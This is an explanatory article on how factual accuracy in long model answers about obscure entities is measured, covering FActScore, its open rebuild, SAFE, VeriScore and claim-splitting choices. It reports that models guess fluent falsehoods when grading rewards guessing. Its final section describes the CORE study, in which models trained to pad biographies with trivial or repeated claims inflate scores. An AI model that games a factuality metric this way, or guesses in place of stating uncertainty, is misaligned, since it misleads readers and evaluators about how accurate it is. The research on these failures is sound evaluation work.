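# Measuring factual accuracy in long answers about little-known entities, and how language models express uncertainty

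## What these tests ask of a model

Long-form factuality evaluation tests language models on answers of a paragraph or more, which contain many separate factual statements. In a typical test, researchers ask a model for a biography or a description of a place, split the answer into short statements and check each one against an evidence source such as Wikipedia or web search results. The entity is the person, place, event, organisation or product that the answer is about. An obscure entity is one about which little has been written; papers also call such entities rare, tail or long-tail. Researchers pay special attention to them because models make more mistakes about them and readers can't tell from the prose. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe models that often answer questions on rare topics with fluent false statements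 instead of expressing uncertainty.

### How a language model stores facts

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write an answer, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Training sets the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that this computation depends on. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token in huge amounts of text, and each round adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This produces a base model. None of the text is labeled true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model gets only examples of fluent language and must approximate the overall distribution from them.

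Facts enter the parameters as a by-product of this prediction task. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) treats a stored fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). A model holds the fact if it produces the object when a prompt supplies the other two. The fact has no database entry, and even the rough location of facts in the network varies between model families. Seeing a fact once is not enough for a model to retain it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted invented facts into pretraining text and tracked their probability over time. Knowledge of a fact built up through many tiny updates and gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again.

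The entity's name ties these pieces together. A request for a biography supplies little except a name, and everything else has to come from what the model learned to associate with that name in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) prevents the model from forming these associations by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders before training.

A model can also store a fact in its parameters and still fail to produce it in an answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage separately from access, the ability to produce a stored fact. To test storage, they gave a model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appeared and let it continue, or asked about the fact with that passage in the prompt. To test access, they asked questions without the passage, in different wordings and in both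 directions, such as "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not produce 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model never stored the fact.

### What later training changes

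A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a second stage, called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of texts, such as questions paired with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before they respond, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied that model. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly.

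Post-training also shapes what a model does when it cannot recall a fact. The model may decline to answer, or it may produce a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that hallucination persists because of how tests are graded. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", a guess can only help the score, and developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess. Hallucinations can also cause harm outside testing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research that contained invented court cases.

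### Closed-book answers and answers with search

A closed-book answer draws only on what the model stored in training. With search, software fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. Search helps most obviously with facts that have changed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of Argentina's men's football team, world champions from 2022 until the final of 2026. A model whose training text ended before that final has the old answer in its parameters, and it may still give that answer when supplied with the right page. When the memorised answer conflicted with the supplied text, the 31 models in that study tended to favour the memorised one more if the model was larger or the entity was mentioned more frequently, though model families differed considerably.

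Browsing can greatly reduce errors in biographies. For its GPT-5 release in August 2025, OpenAI took prompts from FActScore, a benchmark of biographies, and had another model check every claim in the answers on the web. Without browsing, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 24.2% for its predecessor o3, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With browsing, the figures were 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. These averages cover both well-known and obscure people, so they don't show how either model did on the least-known ones. Closed-book performance still matters in practice because, as OpenAI notes, many programs call its models without browsing. It is also a cleaner test of what a model has stored and can recall, since the model can't look anything up.

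### Why a long answer is harder to grade

A short factual question has one correct answer, and a grader can sort most responses into right, wrong and abstained. OpenAI compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of such questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Abstentions need their own category because accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

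Sources define "hallucination rate" differently, so two rates may not be comparable. OpenAI divides the wrong answers by all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of short questions, divides them by the questions that the model did not get right, which measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer. With that formula, o4-mini's rate would rise from 75% to 99%, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's from 26% to 33%. Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the benchmark's highest accuracy, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Right and wrong answers can also increase together. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a net score slightly below the earlier model's but within the margin of error.

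Long answers can't be sorted simply into right and wrong, because they can contain both correct and incorrect statements. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) examined biographies that averaged 26 to 41 facts each, and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking such a sentence simply right or wrong would either accept its errors or discard whatever is correct in it.

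A model's error rate depends a good deal on whether a test counts claims or answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, in ordinary conversations, 12.7% of o3's claims had a major or minor error and 22.0% of its answers had at least one major error. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error even when the share of wrong claims stays the same. If 3.7% of claims are wrong, a biography of thirty claims has about one error on average, and only about a third of such biographies would have none if errors were independent. OpenAI now reports both the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with any error. On prompts chosen for their difficulty, GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

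Another difficulty is that the model chooses what to include. A question about a birthday asks for one specific fact, but a model asked to "tell me about this person" can lower its error rate by saying less. In a mild example from the same ChatGPT data, 9.6% of gpt-5-main's claims were wrong, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o, but gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per answer, 5.9 against 6.8. Whether the newer model's answers are an improvement depends on what the reader needed to know.

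Asking a model one short question for each fact that a biography should contain gives too favourable a picture of its accuracy in long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested models on the same factual questions, asked singly and as part of a longer query. The models were consistently more accurate on the short queries, and when the two results disagreed, the mistake was usually in the long answer.

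### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a model without search access for a biography of the cyclist Ilse Marten. Marten and all the figures that follow are invented. The model writes: "Ilse Marten was a Belgian cyclist, born in Ghent in 1911. Marten raced in the 1930s and won a national title in 1934. Marten later worked as a teacher, married, and died in 1988." These three sentences contain ten atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information.

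| No. | Claim | Model's confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marten was a cyclist | 0.98 | true |
| 2 | Marten was Belgian | 0.95 | true |
| 3 | Marten was born in Ghent | 0.70 | true |
| 4 | Marten was born in 1911 | 0.55 | false |
| 5 | Marten raced in the 1930s | 0.90 | true |
| 6 | Marten won a national title | 0.60 | true |
| 7 | Marten won it in 1934 | 0.40 | false |
| 8 | Marten later taught | 0.35 | false |
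| 9 | Marten married | 0.50 | true |
| 10 | Marten died in 1988 | 0.20 | false |

Six of the answer's ten claims are true, but each of its three sentences contains at least one false claim, so a grader who accepted only fully correct sentences would give it a score of zero.

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence source supports, here 6 of 10, or 60%. This example assumes that the source is complete and correct. Real sources are neither, so "supported" does not mean the same as "true".

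Coverage is the share of required facts that an answer includes. If a good short biography of Marten would give twelve facts, and the six true claims are among them, coverage is 50%. Someone has to compile the list of required facts. For political officials, *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes pooling several candidate biographies, splitting them into single events and keeping the events that archived sources support.

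Abstention means declining to answer, or leaving out a fact, because the model lacks the knowledge. The model could have replied that it had no reliable information on Marten, or written the same biography without the year of death.

Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a claim is to be right, such as the 0.70 for Ghent. The model may give this number itself, or someone else may estimate it from the model's behaviour.

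A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of all the claims to which it gives 0.70, as it did for Ghent, should be true. Ten claims are far too few to test this, but the table looks reasonable. The confidences add up to 6.13, close to the six claims that are true. A flat 0.6 for every claim would match that total just as well, but it wouldn't help a reader find the errors. The confidences in the table do help, because they mostly separate true claims from false ones. All three claims at 0.90 or above are true, and all three at 0.40 or below are false. The only false claim ranked above a true one is the birth year, which has 0.55 while the marriage has 0.50.

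The reader of the biography sees none of this. The text states the year of death, at 0.20, as flatly as it states that Marten was a cyclist, at 0.98. A hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain, could have shown some of the difference, as in "possibly died in 1988". An answer like this therefore raises two separate questions: how much of it is right, and whether the model shows which parts it is unsure of.

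## Factual precision and how it is scored

Many current tests of long answers build on FActScore, a method Min and colleagues published in 2023. A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its answers. People can split the answers into claims and check them by hand, but this is slow and expensive. Language models can also do both jobs to estimate the score people would have given.

### The formula and its assumptions

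For a single answer y, the score is a fraction:

f(y) = claims in y that the evidence source supports / all claims in y

The score of a model M is the average of these fractions over the prompts it answered:

FActScore(M) = average of f(y) over all prompts to which M responds

The invented biography of Ilse Marten has ten claims, six of them supported, so it scores 0.6. Suppose the same model writes a second biography with 18 supported claims out of 20 and declines a third request. The model's FActScore is the average of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.75. The declined request and any facts the answers leave out do not affect the score. Every answer has equal weight whatever its length, so the score differs from the share of supported claims across both biographies, which is 24 of 30, or 0.8.

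The formula rests on three assumptions. The first is that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim. The second is that all claims matter equally, so the claim that Marten is a cyclist counts as much as the year of a title. The third is that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies as the task and Wikipedia as the source because these assumptions hold fairly well there. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people widely and is reasonably consistent. The method does not suit open-ended or disputed subjects, or sources that often disagree, such as the research literature on an unsettled question.

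### How people scored the biographies

For the human study, Min and colleagues drew 183 people, all with Wikipedia pages, from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. They sorted candidates into 20 groups, by five levels of prominence and four world regions, and sampled evenly across the groups so that famous people would not dominate. They gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name, and used fixed rules to find and remove refusals.

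InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, then split each answer into claims. It would turn "He was an American composer, conductor, and musical director" into four claims, one for the nationality and one for each occupation. Human annotators corrected these claims, splitting them further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the automatic splits were usable but tended to be too fine.

A different group of annotators, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, compared each claim with English Wikipedia and gave it one of three labels. "Supported" meant they had found text showing the claim was correct. "Not supported" meant Wikipedia contradicted the claim or they had found no evidence for it. "Irrelevant" meant the claim didn't belong in the biography, whether or not it was true. For example, one biography of Ylona Garcia said she had appeared on Maalaala Mo Kaya. Wikipedia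 didn't support this, so annotators labelled the further claim that Maalaala Mo Kaya is a TV show irrelevant, although it is true. They also used this label when a system wrote about the wrong person, as when a request for John Estes produced sentences about the actor William Estes.

Annotation cost about $4 per answer. Two annotators independently labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of those from PerplexityAI, a system that combines a language model with web search. In about 70% of the disagreements, the claim itself was debatable, such as the claim that Chadwick Boseman, who produced one music video, "was a producer". The assumption that support is undebatable therefore sometimes fails even for biographies, but too rarely to change the scores much.

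Gaps in Wikipedia also caused some scoring errors. The researchers searched the rest of the web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three, including one about a memoir that Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books listed. Thirty claims are too few to give a precise rate, but these gaps probably make scores for obscure people somewhat too low.

The results, in percent, were as follows. The middle three columns are shares that count a declined request as a category of its own.

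| System | Requests answered | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 42.5 |
| ChatGPT | 85.8 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 58.3 |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 71.5 |

These scores are from early systems, and models have improved greatly since, but the table still shows what goes into a FActScore. ChatGPT's 58.3 is its 50.0% rate of supported claims divided by the 85.8% of requests it answered, so scoring only the requests it answered adds more than eight points. InstructGPT almost never declined, so it gains almost nothing.

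FActScore counts irrelevant claims in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones do. Without them, PerplexityAI would score about 85 instead of 71.5, ChatGPT about 65 and InstructGPT about 49. PerplexityAI loses the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its FActScore alone therefore makes its relevant claims look less accurate than they were. All three systems did much worse on obscure people, including PerplexityAI, which used search.

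### Replacing the annotators with models

At $4 per answer, a developer can't check every new model by hand. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic estimator, which works in four steps:

1. InstructGPT splits each sentence of the answer into atomic claims, following worked examples in its prompt.
2. A retrieval program looks through the person's Wikipedia page, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens, and picks the five passages that best match the claim.
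3. A judge receives the five passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?" Where the judge's probabilities are accessible, the estimator compares its probability for "True" with that for "False". Otherwise it looks for either word in the judge's reply.
4. In some versions, a separate model hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how probable that token is. If the average probability is above a threshold, the claim passes. It then counts as supported only if the judge has also accepted it.

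The judge needs the passages to score claims accurately. When ChatGPT judged claims without them, it scored its own biographies at 90.1, compared with 58.3 from the annotators. A model judging from memory tends to accept statements that sound right, and it is least likely to have the correct facts where the model that wrote the biography also lacked them.

Even with passages to check against, a judge can accept a false claim because it sounds plausible. A judge based on LLaMA, an open model from Meta, accepted the unsupported claim that the architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian. The researchers attributed this to an association between the name and the nationality. The word-probability check rejected the claim because a passage called Oboh a Canadian architect. Adding the check lowered the LLaMA judge's score for ChatGPT's biographies from 75.4 to 58.7, almost exactly the score from human evaluation.

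The researchers also tried turning each claim into a question and comparing the answer with the claim, a common method in earlier work on summaries. This did worse because the questions were often vague. For example, the model turned the claim that Oboh was an architect into a question about Oboh's job, and the answer was "Vice President". That was also correct, but it didn't match the claim, so the estimator marked a supported claim as unsupported.

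### What the error rate leaves out

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their estimator. This does not mean that it judged more than 98% of claims correctly. Their error rate is the difference between the estimated score and the human score, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. For a single set of claims:

estimated score − human score = (unsupported claims accepted − supported claims rejected) / all claims

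If 60 of 100 claims are true, a judge that marks five false claims as true and five true claims as false still reports a score of 60%. Its error rate, the difference between the reported and true scores, is zero, although it got ten claims wrong. A judge that marks six false claims as true and makes no other mistakes reports 66%, so it has a higher error rate, 6%, despite getting fewer claims wrong.

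To measure how well judges did on single claims, the researchers also computed an F1 score for finding unsupported claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that were right and the share of unsupported claims it caught, so it is high only when both are high. In the invented example, the judge with ten mistakes has an F1 of 87.5% and the one with six has 91.9%, so F1 ranks them in the opposite order from the error rate.

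The same reversal happened with real judges. In the table below, the judge labeled "LLaMA" used both Wikipedia passages and the word-probability check, and the judge labeled "ChatGPT" used only the passages. A random judge accepts half of all claims.

| | InstructGPT's answers | ChatGPT's answers | PerplexityAI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Score from LLaMA | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
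| Score from ChatGPT | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Score from random judge | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| F1 of LLaMA | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| F1 of ChatGPT | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| F1 of random judge | 52.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |

ChatGPT judged single claims better than LLaMA for all three systems, but its total scores for InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's answers were further from the human totals. Most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which raised its scores. LLaMA made more mistakes, but on these two sets they were divided fairly evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, so they largely cancelled out. On ChatGPT's answers, the random judge missed the human total by 8.3 points, not much more than ChatGPT's 6.8, although the random judge's F1 was far lower.

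The table also shows that the figure of under 2% depends on choosing a suitable judge for each system. The LLaMA judge meets it for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but is off by almost ten points for PerplexityAI. The ChatGPT judge is within a point for PerplexityAI but off by five to seven points for the other two. Knowing which judge suits a new model requires human labels for that model's answers. The researchers recommend running both versions and reporting how closely they agree. This helps, but two judges that agree can still share a bias.

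Many wrong verdicts came from the retrieval step. In a sample of 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT judge, 70% involved claims for which the five retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. For example, checking that an actor was not in a certain film may require reading the whole page and noticing that the film is missing. In another 17%, an unhelpful passage misled the judge, which reached the right verdict when given only the relevant one.

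A total with small errors may be enough for comparing two models, but correcting an answer requires each verdict to be right. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct sentences from biographies it had written, using Wikipedia passages. Its score for matching a human editor's changes rose from 16.8 to 28.3 when they also supplied the human label for each claim. Labels from an automatic judge would have been less accurate, and the estimator's error rate does not measure by how much.

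### Comparing many models at once

The researchers used the estimator to compare 13 sources of biographies: twelve language models and a set of human-written texts from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. The comparison covered 500 new people and 6,500 biographies in all, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The human-written texts scored well above every model. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, but size was far from the only factor. Among models with about 7 billion parameters, Alpaca and Vicuna scored about 40%, MPT Chat 30% and StableLM 17%.

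Models with nearly equal scores could make very different numbers of claims per biography. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's answers averaged 61 claims and ChatGPT's 37. GPT-4 also declined slightly fewer requests. Alpaca's answers averaged about 17 claims, and Vicuna's 46 to 51. Min and colleagues therefore advise reporting the share of declined requests and the average number of claims next to every FActScore.

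The scores from the LLaMA and ChatGPT judges had a correlation of 0.99 across the 13 sources, so the two judges put the sources in nearly the same order with similar spacing. The correlation does not show whether either judge's scores are too high or too low overall, as a later replication of the method made clear.

### OpenFActScore

The original estimator relied on closed commercial models, InstructGPT for splitting and, in one version, ChatGPT for judging. The original LLaMA weights also became hard to obtain as newer versions replaced them. A test that depends on a particular model cannot be repeated exactly once that model is unavailable. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the estimator to work with any model from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried it with four open models: Gemma, Qwen, Llama 3.1 and Olmo.

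Models that were good at splitting text into claims were not necessarily good at judging those claims. Olmo's claims resembled the human-corrected ones about as closely as Gemma's did. Qwen's were much less similar because it tended to write out its reasoning. But Olmo was far too lenient as a judge, giving InstructGPT's biographies a score of 67.1 when annotators had given them 42.5. Lage and Ostermann chose Gemma for judging and Olmo for splitting, partly because Olmo's training data and methods are public.

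They then rescored existing biographies by ten of the models from 2023. The first two columns below give the original scores with each of the two judges, and the last gives the new scores.

| Writer | ChatGPT as judge | LLaMA as judge | OpenFActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1 | 59.9 | 50.1 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6 | 60.4 | 46.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6 | 46.3 | 37.1 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
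| Alpaca 13B | 47.7 | 40.3 | 30.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.9 | 36.9 | 29.1 |
| MPT Chat 7B | 30.1 | 27.9 | 20.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 25.1 | 20.8 | 16.2 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.7 | 17.1 | 13.5 |
| StableLM 7B | 17.3 | 16.3 | 9.2 |

OpenFActScore's results correlate above 0.99 with both original columns. The models rank in the same order under every estimator, except that GPT-4 and ChatGPT change places when LLaMA is the judge. Yet GPT-4's biographies score 73.1, 59.9 or 50.1 depending on the estimator. A FActScore is therefore meaningful mainly when compared with scores from the same estimator. Someone who compared a new model's OpenFActScore with a figure from the 2023 paper could easily mistake a change of method for a difference between models.

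Gemma alone probably doesn't explain the lower scores. When it judged the claims from the human study, InstructGPT scored 48.8, slightly higher than with the ChatGPT judge. InstructGPT fell far below its original scores only in the full pipeline, where Olmo split the text into claims. This suggests that how a model splits text can change the score by many points, although the two tests also used different sets of people.

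The new judges' scores also fell relative to the annotators' as the writing model became more accurate, which matters for today's models. Compared with the annotators, Gemma scored InstructGPT 6.3 points too high, ChatGPT 1.7 too high and PerplexityAI 4.2 too low. Qwen's errors ranged from 0.3 points too high to 18.9 too low. Llama 3.1 and Olmo showed the same pattern.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of an answer's claims that are really supported, a the share of unsupported claims that the judge wrongly accepts, and b the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. Then:

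estimated score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a and b are both 10%, a writer with a true score of 50% gets 50%, because the two kinds of mistake balance. A writer with a true score of 97% gets only 87.6%, because it makes so few false claims that wrong rejections far outnumber wrong acceptances. Its error rate of 3% then appears to be more than 12%. In practice a and b vary from writer to writer, so the formula doesn't predict the scoring errors exactly, but it does show that a judge that was accurate on the systems of 2023 may be badly off for a system that makes few mistakes.

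### What laboratories report now

OpenAI replaced the original estimator with a new checking method for its GPT-5 results on the FActScore prompts. Its reasoning model o3 first listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then took these claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full answer, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors, so lower figures are better.

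The changes make its results hard to compare with earlier FActScores. Claims missing from Wikipedia can now be supported by other web pages, and irrelevant claims, which lowered PerplexityAI's score so much in 2023, are removed at the start. o3 was also both the judge and one of the models tested. This might have biased the scoring towards its own answers, but they were still marked as having several times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking's.

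OpenAI applied the same method to LongFact, a set of questions written by a language model that ask for detailed answers about specific objects, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. When gpt-5-thinking had to answer from memory, with browsing off, OpenAI found errors in 1.1% of its claims about concepts and 1.4% of those about objects, compared with 3.7% for biographies. With browsing on, the gap almost disappeared, with error rates of 0.7% for concepts, 0.8% for objects and 1.0% for biographies. Reporting only an average over the three sets would hide most of the difficulty with biographies.

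The error rate was higher in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where browsing was available. OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, and at least one major error in 4.8% of its answers. People agreed with this automatic grader on 75% of claims, whereas two annotators in the 2023 study had agreed with each other about 91% of the time. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to be right and had caught errors that people missed. That is plausible for a grader that can search the web quickly, but it means the human labels were no longer a firm standard.

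xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a model released that November, also includes a result under the name FActScore. It comes from 500 biography questions, which the model answered with web search but without extended reasoning. Here, too, the figure is an error rate. VentureBeat gives it as 2.97%, down from 9.89% for the earlier Grok 4 Fast. Read on the original scale, where higher is better, the newer model would seem to get 97% of its claims wrong. On questions sampled from real use, the error rate fell from 12.09% to 4.22%. xAI computed that rate for each answer and then averaged over answers, as in the original formula. It isn't safe to rank Grok 4.1 against gpt-5-thinking on these figures, since a difference of two points is well within what a change of judge can produce.

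By September 2026, OpenAI was using a different kind of test, described in the section on hallucinations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company gave the model ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. The section contains no results for FActScore or LongFact.

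Unlike the biography prompts, this test concentrates on errors that real users noticed. It may miss many mistakes about obscure subjects, since users can flag only what they recognise as wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use, because it chose cases that had already caused problems.

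## What counts as a claim and what counts as support

Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims, and both numbers depend on the evaluator's choices. Splitting sentences into claims differently changes the total, and using a different evidence source changes how many claims count as supported.

### How finely to cut a sentence

The invented biography says that Marten won a national title in 1934. The title is real, but the year is wrong. As a single claim, the statement is false and scores zero. It scores 50% if it is split into "Marten won a national title" and "Marten won it in 1934". Some splitters produce a series of increasingly detailed claims: "Marten won a title", "Marten won a national title", "Marten won a national title in 1934". Two of those three claims are true, so the score is 67%, although the text is the same.

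Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on real biographies. They took the texts that twelve models had written for the FActScore comparison and ran them through seven versions of the splitting step, with the same judge each time. Six versions asked a language model to divide each sentence, using different instructions or examples. The seventh used a grammatical parser to find the statements and a language model only to make them readable. The results for three of the writers, with four of the splitters, were:

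| Splitter | Claims per GPT-4 biography | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score | Alpaca 65B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest prompt | 36.2 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 42.8 |
| FActScore's prompt | 57.9 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 46.9 |
| Finest prompt | 77.7 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 44.0 |
| Parser | 63.6 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 |

With the prompted splitters, more than doubling the number of claims changed GPT-4's score by less than four points and did not change the ranking of the three models that wrote the biographies. The parser distorted the scores far more because many of its claims were not in the text. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", which no Wikipedia page is likely to state, and also produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 83% of the claims it drew from GPT-4's biographies followed from the original sentences, compared with 94% for Alpaca's. GPT-4 therefore lost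 about twice as many points as Alpaca and fell from first place to third.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not make. With that filter, GPT-4's score under the parser rose to 43.8, above Alpaca's 39.4 but still just below ChatGPT's 45.1.

### Claims that lose their context

The claim "Marten won it in 1934" can be understood only with the claim before it, because "it" could refer to anything. "He won it in 1934" also leaves out the winner's name. FActScore's splitter produces such claims, and *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game." This does limited harm in FActScore, because its estimator is already directed to the right person's Wikipedia page, but an evaluator that searches the whole web needs the person's name.

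SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, tries to put the context back. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2024 along with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote. SAFE works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added.
2. It rewrites each claim, replacing pronouns and other vague references with what they stand for.
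3. It decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.
4. It writes a Google query, reads the results and can search again, over several rounds.
5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

The additional steps are slow and costly. Song and colleagues report that 100 claims took 35 minutes with GPT-4 when processed one after another. The fixed instructions for rewriting claims and checking relevance cost about $1.70 per 100 claims at 2024 prices, not counting the text of the claims or the searches. Song and colleagues also found that the relevance check discarded some claims it should have kept.

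Their own method, VeriScore, avoids both steps. A model reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after it, and extracts only verifiable claims. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place or identity needed to recognise it. Opinions, advice and fiction yield no claims, so they can't lower the score. The method extracted about two claims per sentence from biographies written by GPT-4, but only 0.03 per sentence from its short stories. Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's in 93% of 360 comparisons. They were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so their preference doesn't show that the final scores are more accurate. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

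Too much added context causes the opposite problem. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) give the example of "The album was released in 2018", which a rewriting step expanded to say that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album was released in 2018. A source that confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the claim. Gunjal and Durrett had a model write test articles that left out exactly one such detail, and reviewed the failures by hand. SAFE's rewriting added a harmful extra detail to 1.7% of claims, and a simpler rewriting prompt did so to 9.6%. Gunjal and Durrett propose adding only as much as the claim needs to stand alone, and choosing details that many sources are likely to mention, such as "rugby player" instead of the name of a former club.

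Names and pronouns account for less than half of the lost context. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE's splitter had extracted from answers to ordinary user questions. About 13% were incomplete. Of these, 51% had lost a condition, 38% had an ambiguous name or concept, and 6% lacked one side of a comparison. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE's version dropped the condition, which turned a hypothetical into a forecast. The splitter also missed an average of 1.24 temporal or causal links per answer. The breakdown of errors rests on fewer than 60 incomplete claims from 14 prompts, and biographies probably contain fewer conditions than answers about markets.

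VeriFact, the method in that paper, adds a repair step after splitting. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing links, and any claim flagged by at least one of them is sent for repair. Each model alone agreed poorly with the annotators, but together they caught 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing links. False alarms matter little, because rewriting a complete claim usually leaves it intact. A model then adds the lost context or writes a new claim that states the missing link. VeriFact produced 19% fewer incomplete claims than the best competing method, and its repair step cut missing links by 37%.

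### Trivial and repeated claims

A model that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect FActScore for its biography of Joe Biden. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far models could exploit this weakness. They wrote a few uninformative biographies, some full of obvious statements and some repeating an easy fact in different words, and trained models to imitate them. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B, a small open model. CORE is also the name of the filter they propose as a remedy.

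| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Full of obvious statements | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |

Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 with obvious statements. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies, then padded the texts with empty sentences. With enough padding, the falsified versions outscored the originals.

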